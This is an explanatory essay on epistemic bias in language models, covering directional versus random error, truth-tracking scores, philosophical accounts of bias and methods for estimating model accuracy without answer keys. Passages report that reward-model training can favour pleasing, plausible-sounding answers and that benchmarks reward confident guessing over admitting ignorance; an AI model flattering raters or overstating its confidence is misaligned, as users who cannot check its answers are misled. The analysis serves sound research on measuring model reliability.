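# Epistemic bias in language models: leaning toward or away from the truth when users cannot check

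## What epistemic bias is and how it differs from ordinary error

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text in reply. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote. These systems still sometimes give false information.

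Epistemic bias is a systematic lean in what a model asserts, measured against the truth. ("Epistemic" means "related to knowledge.") If a model denies true claims far more often than it affirms false ones, its mistakes have a direction, and a person who relies on many of its answers will end up with beliefs skewed in that direction. Social bias, the more familiar topic, is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. A model that described men and women evenly but overstated how well every medicine works would have an epistemic bias but no social bias. This use of "bias" assumes that truth, like fairness, can be a standard to measure against.

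### How training relates to truth

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust it to better predict the next word. The resulting model imitates the text. Nobody checks whether each sentence is true in this stage, so if people often write a false sentence, the model becomes more likely to produce it.

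Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model would still produce errors after training on text that had none. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood in a model's output.) Their proof relates generating text to an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used for this sorting by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The proof shows that a model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting (the exact bound subtracts two terms that are usually small). No model can sort statements reliably when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theorem implies that a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20%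 of birthdays wrong.

Post-training then turns the imitator into an assistant. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. The score stands for human approval, and a rater who does not know the correct answer can approve one that only sounds right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that reward models can be imperfect proxies for truthfulness, and that training a model to score well on them may favour plausible-sounding responses that please people without being fully faithful.

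Post-training can still improve accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers, and some researchers now propose training objectives that directly penalize hallucination. But ratings reflect the truth only through what raters know and like, so the model can learn mistaken beliefs that raters share.

### Random and directional error

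A bathroom scale can be wrong in two ways. It can read a little high one morning and a little low the next, or it can show two kilos too many every day. The JCGM, an international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, calls the first kind random error. It changes unpredictably across repeated measurements and, the JCGM notes, is generally assumed to average out to zero. The second kind is systematic error, which stays constant or changes predictably.

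Kalai and colleagues report what look like specimens of each, though they do not sort them this way. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. They also asked it how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. There is one. In ten separate trials the model answered 2 or 3 every time. The dates look like scatter, although three answers are too few to be sure. The letter counts are all too high, so averaging them brings nobody to the right number. (Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before a final answer, do count letters correctly, the same researchers note. The example illustrates a direction and is no guide to what current models can do.)

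The difference is easy to quantify with yes/no questions. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions such as "Does this clinic open on Saturdays?", and the right answer is yes for 500 of them. Model A wrongly answers yes 50 times (false affirmations) and wrongly answers no 50 times (false denials). Model B makes 100 false denials and no false affirmations. Both models are 90% accurate, so a test that reports only accuracy would not distinguish them.

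Suppose someone uses the answers to estimate how common Saturday opening is. Model A gives 450 correct yeses and 50 mistaken ones, for a total of 500, which is exactly the true number. Model B gives 400 yeses, all correct, but its total understates Saturday opening by ten percentage points because it misses 100 open clinics and never counts a closed one as open. A bigger survey would not correct this. Over 100,000 clinics with the same mix and the same error rates, model B's answers would still put the share at about 40%.

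### The truth-tracking score

Neither accuracy nor Youden's J, the standard measure of whether yes/no answers track the truth, shows the difference between the two models. W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating medical tests. It is the chance that the model answers yes when the claim is true, minus the chance that it answers yes when the claim is false. For model A, J is 450/500 − 50/500 = 0.8, and for model B it is 400/500 − 0/500 = 0.8.

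*Youden's J Statistic* (Weisstein) gives the same quantity in medical terms, as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is the chance that someone with the condition tests positive, and specificity is the chance that someone without it tests negative. J runs from −1 to 1. A J of 1 means there are no mistakes. A J of 0 means a yes is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the answers carry no information about the claim.

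"Toward or away from the truth" refers to the sign of J. A positive J means the model is more likely to answer yes to true claims than to false ones, and a negative J means the opposite. A model C that answers yes to 30% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones has a J of −0.4. On the clinic questions, it would give 150 correct yeses and 350 mistaken ones. The total of 500 would be right, but the model would be wrong about 700 of the 1,000 clinics. Users who didn't know that J was negative would go to many closed clinics, while anyone who did know could reverse all of model C's answers and be right 70% of the time.

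So directional error needs its own number. A simple one is false affirmations minus false denials, divided by the number of questions: zero for model A, minus ten percentage points for model B, and zero for model C, despite its terrible J. The two quantities meet in a formula that epidemiologists use to recover the true frequency of a disease from imperfect tests, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives. In the terms used above it reads:

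share of yes answers = J × true share of yes + rate of false affirmations among false claims

For model B this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.4, and for model A it gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. The formula also shows that model A's exact total owed something to luck. Keep both models' error rates fixed, change only how many of the 1,000 clinics really open on Saturdays, and the yes counts become:

| Clinics that open on Saturdays | Yes answers from model A | Yes answers from model B |
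|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 500 | 500 | 400 |
| 900 | 820 | 720 |

Where Saturday opening is rare, model A overstates it by eight points, because there are 900 chances for a false affirmation and only 100 for a false denial. Its errors cancelled out earlier only because the correct answers were half yes and half no. J stays at 0.8 in every row. Directional error therefore depends on both the model and the set of questions, and a figure from a balanced test may not hold for the lopsided questions of ordinary use.

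The same problem occurs in medicine. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, point out that the share of people who test positive in a survey is a biased estimate of how many have the condition, and that many published studies report it uncorrected. The correction inverts the formula by subtracting the false-affirmation rate from the observed share and dividing the result by J. For model B, 0.4 divided by 0.8 gives the true share of 0.5. When J is zero, the share cannot be corrected because the answers contain no information about the truth.

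J can also vary by subject. A model might score 0.8 over a thousand mixed questions but below zero on the twenty that concern a popular myth, because so few questions barely affect the overall score.

### Forms a lean can take

J applies only to yes-or-no answers. Much of what people ask chatbots needs a longer answer, which can be biased even if every sentence in it is true.

The plainest form of epistemic bias is a false statement. Someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the model repeats the old belief that it does. Omission is harder to spot. A person about to drive asks for the side effects of an allergy tablet and gets an accurate list that leaves out drowsiness. Emphasis can mislead in a similar way even when nothing is left out. A family asks about a town they might move to and reads three warm paragraphs on its schools, then half a sentence on the river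 that floods each spring. A scholar of technology law and policy raises this concern about emphasis in an article in Stuff, writing that models can select and frame accurate information in ways that make some viewpoints more prominent than others, often without the user realising.

Misplaced confidence is another form of epistemic bias. "The last train leaves at 23:40" reads the same whether the time comes from a timetable or a guess. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) treats misplaced confidence as a layer of bias beneath a text's explicit content, separate from bias about social groups. Readers use a claim's wording to judge whether it is settled knowledge, an indirect inference or uncertain, so wording that misrepresents this distorts how much they trust the claim.

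Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why language models would be overconfident. Most tests of these models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and deducting points for wrong answers accordingly. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise the expected score only if the model were more than 90% likely to be right. Their argument is about incentives, and finding out how overconfident a given model is requires measuring its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that are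 correct.

A single mistake, such as a wrong train time, is an ordinary error, whether it comes from a false statement, an omission or misplaced emphasis. A model is biased when its errors repeatedly favor the same side, for example when it often leaves out a treatment's side effects but never its benefits. Omission and emphasis are harder to score than false statements because the scorer must first decide what a complete and well-proportioned answer would contain.

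### Other uses of the term

"Epistemic bias" has no settled meaning. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) uses the phrase for distortions in how models represent and organise knowledge, chiefly the overrepresentation of mainstream science from Global North institutions at the expense of Global South scholarship and emerging fields. *Insidious by Design* (2026), which concerns higher education in the Global South, describes a related bias that it calls "neither random nor trivial". The models it examined excluded African knowledge traditions from their text, even though the text contained no nonsense, obvious slurs or arithmetical errors.

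Favouring one culture's knowledge only partly overlaps with leaning against the truth. If a model leaves out well-supported findings because they come from Nairobi rather than Boston, its omissions lean in one direction. *Insidious by Design* also objects that models take the individual as the basic unit of analysis. Correct answers can't settle that objection, because it rests on a standard other than accuracy.

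Other writers mean human-like reasoning errors, which they usually call "cognitive bias". *CogBias* (2026) includes confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, traces such errors to three sources: human writing that already contains them, features of model design that make the order of the input matter too much, and biased human raters. These errors are faults in how a model reaches an answer, whereas epistemic bias, in the sense of a lean against the truth, is a pattern in the answers themselves. Confirmation bias may well cause such a lean, but bad reasoning can also produce errors in no consistent direction, and sound reasoning from one-sided sources can produce answers that lean badly.

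Some research on bias about social groups also uses the word "epistemic". *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) redefines social bias as misplaced entitlement, a term it borrows from philosophy. Entitlement is roughly the right to accept a basic assumption, such as that people are generally trustworthy, which nobody could justify by evidence without circular reasoning.

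### When a user cannot check

A person with a timetable can spot a wrong train time. Directional error does its damage when nobody can check the answer, which happens for three quite different reasons.

Sometimes users cannot check a model's answer because no answer exists yet. For example, a town council may have to vote this spring on a new bus line without knowing whether it will pay for itself within ten years. In other cases the answer exists but the user lacks the expertise to recognise it, like a patient who reads a model's explanation of a blood test and cannot tell a good explanation from a fluent bad one. And sometimes a competent person could check, but only by doing the work the model was meant to save, like a lawyer reading all 5,000 contracts she had asked a model to summarise.

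These situations differ from automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the tendency to trust AI outputs without sufficient scrutiny. More diligence would help a person who could check but doesn't, whereas it would not help the council and would help the patient only if it led her to a doctor.

According to a note in the JCGM's definition of systematic error, such an error can be known or unknown, and people can correct for it when they know it. The owner of the bad scale can subtract two kilos. A user of model B who knew its error rates could likewise correct its count of 400 yeses to the true 500, but measuring those rates requires comparing the model's answers with correct ones, which this user does not have. The count of 400 alone could come from a model that leans toward no, toward yes, or neither way.

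## The argument that bias can concern accuracy itself

Model B missed 100 open clinics and never counted a closed one as open, but it treated no group of people worse than another. Many readers would sooner call it inaccurate than biased. Most research on bias in language models is about unfairness, especially toward marginalized groups, as *Cognitive bias in large language models* notes. The argument for using the word more widely has no obvious founding text, so the version below is reconstructed from claims by several philosophers and computer scientists.

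1. A bias is a systematic departure from a norm, meaning a standard that something can meet or fail to meet.
2. Truth is a norm for assertions that people use as information.
3. A language model's assertions can depart from the truth systematically, including on subjects that have nothing to do with social groups.
4. So a language model can be biased about accuracy itself, with no social group involved.

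Step 4 follows if the other three hold, and each of those has critics.

### Kelly's account of bias

Step 1 adapts a definition that Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, defends in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). The word "bias" began as a term in sport. In an excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly, Kelly explains that it meant the extra weight, usually lead, on one side of the balls in English lawn bowls, which made them roll in a curve.

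Kelly holds that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Kishore's 2024 review of Kelly's book *Bias*). Another review, in Public Discourse (2023), illustrates this with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. If a court convicts an innocent person because a witness made a mistake, it has failed to meet the standard, but one such failure doesn't indicate bias. If the judge assumes that defendants of a certain race are probably guilty, the failures become systematic and the court is biased. The reviewer acknowledges that a faulty process could have the same effect, so bias doesn't require a prejudiced person.

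Coins, dice and methods of predicting the weather can be biased, just as people can. To account for this, Kelly distinguishes two senses of "biased", according to the review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In the pejorative sense, the word is a criticism, as when a referee favors one team. In the non-pejorative sense, it means only that something departs from a standard of correctness, as when a coin lands heads too often. A language model seems closer to a weather forecast than to a referee, so someone could call it biased without blaming it.

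Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the non-pejorative sense of "bias" and thinks it fails to protect Kelly's account from counterexamples. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), rejects the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of "bias" is a misuse. If Berker is right, calling a model biased always criticises it, and step 2 must supply a norm that can support the criticism.

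Step 1 is also stronger than Kelly's own view. He holds that biases typically involve systematic departures from norms, but the argument depends on the converse, that a systematic departure is enough to make something biased. As Kishore points out, Kelly does not claim that bias and systematic departure are identical. He offers an explication, a more precise version of an everyday concept that may differ from ordinary usage in borderline cases. The argument therefore relies on a strengthened version of Kelly's framework, which is open to counterexamples.

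### Narrower and wider definitions

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum reject step 1. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), they reserve the word "bias" for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favor of others. They discuss a software fault in the Patriot missile system, which US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. The longer the system ran, the less accurately it predicted the position of an incoming missile. Friedman and Nissenbaum connect the fault to at least 28 deaths but leave it out of their analysis because the error, though systematic, was not unfair. They would presumably leave out model B for the same reason.

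David Danks and Alex John London take the opposite view in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017). They use "bias" for any deviation from a standard, which can be statistical, moral or legal. An estimate that deviates from the true value in a population is statistically biased, regardless of whom it affects. The same algorithm can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, and Danks and London note that developers sometimes deliberately introduce a statistical bias to reduce a moral one.

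The two definitions are consistent with the same facts about the Patriot and the clinics, but they lead an auditor to look for different things. An auditor who used Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition could examine model B thoroughly, find no unfair treatment and certify it as unbiased, and people planning Saturday health care from its answers would still be ten percentage points off. Their definition suits their purpose of morally criticizing computer systems, but Danks and London's is more useful to a person who wants information. It also fits how psychologists talk about bias. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, describe cognitive biases as systematic distortions, with no mention of groups.

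Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a still wider definition that drops the norm altogether. On her "functional" account, a bias is whatever lets a system settle on one conclusion when its evidence fits several. In her main example, a shaded circle on a flat page could be a bump, a hollow or a flat drawing. People usually see a bump or a hollow, depending on the shading, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. That assumption misleads them about the page, though it works well outdoors. Machine learning needs such assumptions too, since without them a program could not generalize from its training examples to new cases.

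If Johnson is right, the conclusion in step 4 is true but trivial, because every model that generalizes has biases, including the most accurate one. Johnson acknowledges that a separate theory must pick out the bad biases. Kelly objects in *In Defense of Bias* that many standard cases of bias don't involve evidence that fits several conclusions. His account has an advantage for a user who wants to know whether a model misleads, because it specifies what the model departs from.

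### Truth or evidence

Suppose a model has read every published trial of a drug and reports that most found a benefit, but the manufacturers never published their failed trials and the drug does nothing. If the model concludes that the drug works, its answer fits the available evidence but is false.

The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* would deny that this is bias. The reviewer argues that people who once believed the sun goes around the earth were mistaken but not biased, because their belief fit their evidence. On this view, truth is the goal of belief, but the norm for believers is to follow the evidence, so step 2 would name the wrong norm.

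The objection has force when the question is whether to criticise a believer, but a person deciding whether to take the drug needs to know whether it works. If a factory sets its bathroom scales against a faulty weight, every owner gets a wrong reading, even though each scale works exactly as it was set. Kelly applies the same thought to people. In the abstract of a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he maintains that someone can be biased because of their social environment even if their own thinking works impeccably, though he admits that many people find this deeply counterintuitive. The argument about models needs only the weaker claim that truth is the right standard for an output that someone uses as information, whatever standard is right for judging how the output was produced.

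Measuring against the truth also avoids a dispute that complicates research on reasoning. In the Wason selection task, a psychological test, people see four cards showing an ace, a king, a two and a seven. They choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other". Logically, the answer is the ace and the seven, because only an ace without a two can break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose that pair. Most tend to choose the ace and the two, which looks like a bias.

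*Cognitive bias in large language models* recounts a defense by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater of people who turn the ace and the two. If people are trying to learn whether aces and twos tend to go together, and assume that both are fairly rare, those are the most informative cards to turn. This choice is a bias by the standard of logic but sensible by the standard of probability, and the paper uses this to argue that some alleged biases in language models may not be biases either. But the answer to a factual question, such as whether a clinic opens on Saturdays, doesn't depend on which standard of reasoning is used.

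Evidence can still be the right standard for other purposes. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*, which recasts social bias as misplaced entitlement, uses it to study prejudice. An assumption such as "only people from group A are generally trustworthy" counts as misplaced because people who hold it treat it as foundational, although available evidence can defeat it. The researchers give a model a prejudiced text and ask it to describe a person who would find the text acceptable. The prompt contains no information about that person, so the correct response is "Unknown". A model that reads "women are too emotional to lead" and answers that the person is a man has drawn a conclusion about an individual from a pattern in a group, which is unjustified even if the person is a man.

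So a test can use a standard of knowledge and still be about social groups. The standard a bias departs from is separate from the subject it concerns, and a bias can depart from more than one standard. For example, a model that answered some groups of users less accurately than others would depart from both truth and fairness.

### Whether bias comes with the design

Step 3 is only that models can depart from the truth systematically. The position paper *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) argues for a much stronger claim, that harmful biases are an inevitable consequence of how these models work.

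Resnik's argument starts from pretraining, which rewards a model for imitating human text. To do this well, the model has to capture much of what underlies the text. Resnik's list of what it captures includes grammar and everyday physics, as well as stereotypes and the "treatment of misinformation on par with facts".

He then compares three statements about nurses in present-day America: that they work in healthcare, that they usually wear blue at work, and that they tend to wear a dress to formal events. The first is true by definition, and the other two are true as things stand. Relying on the third is often unacceptable, as when a party guest assumes that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. On Resnik's view, the statistics of text don't mark this difference, so pretraining gives a model no basis for drawing it. He expects later training to help only up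 to a point, because a model may learn to describe the difference or avoid overt stereotypes while keeping the underlying associations.

The argument applies in part to accuracy. The frequency of a sentence is an unreliable guide both to whether it is true and to whether relying on it is acceptable. But all three of Resnik's statements about nurses are true. His example concerns the misuse of accurate statistics, so it doesn't directly support the claim that models assert falsehoods. Even if some bias is inevitable, a model need not lean the wrong way on any particular question, since training can reduce common misconceptions, as Kalai and colleagues reported.

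Resnik also offers a formula, which shows why a measure of bias about accuracy has to mention the truth. As a first attempt he defines bias by how little a system's output depends on its input:

bias = 1 ÷ D(outputs given this input ‖ outputs regardless of input)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a model answers no to every question, its answers have the same distribution whatever the input, so D is zero and the bias is infinite. This matches the everyday idea of someone who can't be swayed by any evidence.

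If a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions perfectly, half of them with yes, its answer is equally likely to be yes or no before the question is known and certain afterward. D is then one bit, so the bias is 1. A second model that gets every question wrong has the same D and the same bias. The truth-tracking score from the previous section is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. Resnik intends his first formula to be neutral between good and bad biases, and he adds a norm to define harmful ones; for bias about accuracy, that norm is truth.

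### Systematic mistakes that nobody calls bias

Johnson objects to Kelly's account with the case of someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". This person departs systematically from a norm, yet it would be odd to call the habit a bias. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds the case of a basketball referee. When a player with the ball runs into a defender, the foul is "charging", but if the defender moved sideways into the player's path, it is "blocking" and counts against the defender. This referee calls charging in both situations, equally often for both teams. The reviewer thinks he is incompetent but unbiased.

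These cases refute step 1 as it stands, because they show that a departure can be systematic without being a bias. Step 1 can be repaired by requiring that the errors favor one answer over another, which random errors don't do. The errors in the "girdle" case favor no answer. The referee's mistakes do have a direction, because they all go against the player with the ball. He treats the two teams equally but favors defenders over attackers, so a league that used his calls to estimate how common charging is would get too high a figure. According to Public Discourse, Kelly asks what a person is biased for or against. Whether the referee counts as biased depends on whether the speaker means bias between the teams or bias between attackers and defenders.

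This use of "bias" still stretches the ordinary meaning of the word somewhat. If a pupil always drops a zero in long division, and so gets 21 instead of 201 when dividing 1,206 by 6, the pupil's wrong answers will always be too low. A statistician could call the results biased, but few people would call the pupil biased. Readers who find the word misleading here can use "directional error" instead without changing the rest of the argument.

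### A lean toward the truth

If bias means departing from a norm and truth is the norm, a model that leans toward the truth cannot be biased. Yet people do speak of a bias toward the truth, and leaning toward it sounds like the same kind of thing as leaning away from it.

The objection is correct if truth is the only standard. Kelly's account then gives no reason to call a positive truth-tracking score a bias. Only the remaining mistakes can be a bias, and only if they favor one side.

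A true answer can still break a norm other than accuracy. Suppose a model fact-checks two candidates in a debate. It checks everything the first candidate says and a tenth of what the second says, and all its verdicts are correct. Readers will learn about many more of the first candidate's falsehoods. The model has broken a norm that Kelly calls symmetry, which requires treating like cases alike. If it had checked both candidates equally and found more falsehoods from the first, the lopsided result would not break this norm, because the cases would have differed.

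A true belief can also violate the norm of evidence. Kelly describes a thinker who believes without any evidence that pit bulls are dangerous. In his example they are dangerous, but Kelly still counts the thinker as biased. A model can also be right without considering the evidence. Suppose it is given 1,000 claims that some food supplement cures an illness, 950 of them false, and it answers no to all of them regardless of the details. It is 95% accurate, but its truth-tracking score is zero because it never says yes, and all 50 of its mistakes are denials of true claims. A user who saw only the accuracy might think the model was good at judging supplements, even though it would reject any that worked.

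### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that the term fits language models, which are designed to produce convincing text rather than to convey truths. If so, a model might seem unable to lean either toward the truth or away from it.

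Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give a technical version of this idea in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describing text generation as a walk through a network of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word, given the text so far, and picks a word. Developers can adjust how often it picks less probable words, but this changes only how the model samples and adds no test of truth. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, and nothing inside the model distinguishes them.

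Even if a model is indifferent to truth, its errors may lean in one direction. A politician who says whatever a crowd enjoys hearing may not care about the truth, but his falsehoods will mostly flatter the crowd. Indifference to truth means that truth does not determine the output, and whatever does determine it may favor falsehood on some subjects and truth on others. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, probability concentrates on frequent constructions and dominant ways of framing a subject, so the walk is "dynamically biased toward high-density basins". Where a myth appears more often than its correction in the training text, this bias favors the myth.

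The claim of indifference is disputed. Hussain, Mata and Wulff argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who dismiss models as "just" next-word predictors rarely specify or demonstrate which critical abilities the models lack. The argument for bias about accuracy does not depend on settling this dispute, since one-sided output is possible on either view.

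A related worry is that norms don't apply to models at all, because models may lack consciousness or control over what they do. *Cognitive bias in large language models* responds with a "surrogate account", on which a pattern counts as a cognitive bias in a model if it would be one in a human. In an example borrowed from a classic experiment, a person sees a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous male actors but recalls more women than men, because famous names come to mind more easily. On this account, a model that makes the same mistake under similar conditions shows the same bias, whatever is going on inside it. Judging accuracy barely requires this comparison with humans, because the list contains more men and anyone can check the model's statement against it.

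### Questions without an agreed answer

When people disagree about the facts, whoever writes the answer key takes a side. If a model departs from the key, either the model or the key may be biased. Kelly's account of bias predicts such disputes, and in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2024) he uses it to explain why accusations of bias so often provoke countercharges. People who disagree about the truth will also disagree about who has departed from it, and each tends to see the other as biased. The reviewer in Public Discourse, who opposes abortion, recalls a colleague asking how he could cover the subject fairly in class. When he asked whether she would wonder the same about a professor who shared her view, she said, "But that's different."

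A reply has to separate two kinds of contested question. Some have an answer that nobody can yet establish, such as whether the town's new bus line will pay for itself within ten years. A model can lean toward or away from the truth on these questions, and disagreement means only that nobody can show the lean for now. Other questions, such as how much the town should spend on buses rather than parks, depend on values and so may have no true answer, or none that the parties could recognize as true. The argument doesn't apply to these, because there is no truth for step 2 to rely on. A model could still be one-sided about the budget, but it would be violating a norm of even-handedness rather than accuracy.

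The objection still has some force for factual questions, because a charge of bias is only as reliable as the accuser's knowledge of the facts. If the people who write an answer key share a model's mistaken belief, the model's error will be scored as correct. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Kelly ends by speculating that people with accurate views on a topic tend to judge other sources on it well and so become even more accurate, while people with biased views tend to trust the wrong sources and become even less accurate. If he is right, users with biased views most need to know whether a model is biased but are the least able to tell.

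### From "can" to "does"

The word "can" in steps 3 and 4 limits what the argument establishes. If the argument succeeds, bias about accuracy is a coherent category, and a developer who shows that a model treats all groups alike has not yet shown that its answers are free of bias. But analyzing the concept cannot establish that a particular model overstates the benefits of medicines or undercounts clinics, so someone has to examine the model's output.

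## What outputs alone can and cannot reveal

Suppose a user asks a model 1,000 yes/no questions and records the answers, but has no answer key. School algebra is enough to work out how much the user can learn about the model's accuracy from those answers.

### One model

The record gives a single number, the share of yes answers. J, the truth-tracking score, is the yes-rate on true claims minus the yes-rate on false claims, so the earlier formula for the share of yes answers can also be written as

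share of yes answers = (share of true claims × yes-rate on true claims) + (share of false claims × yes-rate on false claims)

The user knows only the left side. The right side has three unknowns, since the share of false claims is just one minus the share of true claims, and one equation cannot settle three unknowns. If 40% of the answers are yes, all of these models fit:

| Model | Share of true claims | Yes-rate on true claims | Yes-rate on false claims | J |
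|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Model B from the clinic example | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Ignores the question | any | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Always wrong | 60% | 0% | 100% | −1 |

A 40% share of yes answers is consistent with every value of J from −1 to 1. Asking 100,000 questions would measure the 40% more precisely but would not rule out any row of the table.

### Adding models

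The user can also put the same questions to a second model and compare the answers. The user can then measure how often each model says yes and how often both do, and the rates of the other combinations follow from these. But these three measurements are too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the share of claims that are true and each model's yes-rates on true claims and on false ones.

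This shortage remains even if the models' errors are independent among the true claims and among the false claims. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives an example that can be restated in terms of J. Two models each say yes half the time, and they agree on 62% of the questions. If half the claims are true, the first model could have a J of 0.8 and the second 0.3, or the other way round, or both could have a J of about 0.49. The record determines only the product of the two scores, which is 0.24.

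The same problem arises when one model grades another. In a second example from Hanada and Futami, a fallible grader labels cases for which a predictor has stated probabilities. The same labels and probabilities fit both a grader that errs 20% of the time with a predictor that is off by 12.5 percentage points on average, and a grader that errs 10% of the time with a predictor that is off by about 15.6 points. In this example, a user who assumes the grader is more accurate must therefore conclude that the predictor is less accurate.

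With two models, outputs alone can sometimes be enough to estimate how often each model errs. In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter considered two imperfect medical tests used in two populations, one with more disease than the other. Each population supplies three measurements, which together match the six unknowns: the share of people with the disease in each population, and each test's rate of positive results among people with and without it. The method works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations. If the two populations were questions about urban clinics and questions about rural clinics, a model that answers better about cities than about villages would break that condition.

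With three models, there are as many independent measurements as unknowns, even without any grouping. Three yes/no answers can form eight patterns, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: six yes-rates and the share of true claims. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method for this situation. It dealt with patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the patient's true response. The method estimates the true responses from the current guess at each observer's error rates, re-estimates the error rates from those responses, and repeats until the figures stop changing.

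*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model behind this method a simplification of reality, but also a "workhorse" of crowdsourcing, which means paying many people to label data. The model's key assumption is that errors are independent.

Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a solution, but here it is possible to see how one arises. Take the share of questions to which models 1 and 2 both say yes, and subtract the share expected if their answers were unrelated, which is the product of their separate yes shares. Call the difference their excess agreement. If their errors are independent, the models can agree more than chance only because both respond to the truth, and

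excess agreement of models 1 and 2 = t × (1 − t) × J₁ × J₂

where t is the share of true claims. Suppose half the claims are true, so that t × (1 − t) is 0.25. The excess agreement is 0.12 for models 1 and 2, 0.10 for models 1 and 3, and 0.075 for models 2 and 3. Multiply the two figures that involve model 1 and divide by the remaining one:

0.12 × 0.10 ÷ 0.075 = 0.16 = 0.25 × J₁²

J₂ and J₃ cancel out, leaving J₁² equal to 0.64, so J₁ appears to be 0.8. The same steps give 0.6 for model 2 and 0.5 for model 3. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) builds on this structure to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of each of three or more classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. A user who doesn't know t can get it from a similar quantity computed from three classifiers at once.

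So when errors are independent, outputs alone can reveal a lot. Hanada and Futami tested their own version on four data sets, simulating annotators by flipping correct labels at random. On an income data set, a predictor's stated probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. Adjusting the predictor to match the annotators' average label raised this to 9.2 points. When they estimated the annotators' error rates from the labels and corrected for them before adjusting the predictor, it fell to 0.8 points, without using any correct labels.

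### The mirror image

The last step of the calculation for model 1 skipped something. If J₁² is 0.64, J₁ could also be −0.8.

The second solution fits the data as well as the first, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout any account of the data leaves every answer unchanged. For example, if 40% of claims are true and a model says yes to 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, it says yes 48% of the time. It also says yes 48% of the time if 60% of claims are true and it says yes to 20% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. The swap reverses the sign of every J, but because the answers don't change, neither does the rate of any pattern of answers, however many models there are. A panel of good models therefore produces the same record as a panel of equally bad ones.

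Choosing between the two solutions requires an assumption from outside the record. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the classifiers beat chance. Hanada and Futami need only one annotator to beat chance, but the user must pick that annotator in advance. Knowing that fewer than half of the claims are true would also work, because more than half would be true in the mirror-image solution.

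The assumption that most models beat chance looks safe for a broad mix of questions. It is much less safe for a narrow set where a common misconception or a shared weakness could mislead every model, and users most need to know the sign of J for those questions.

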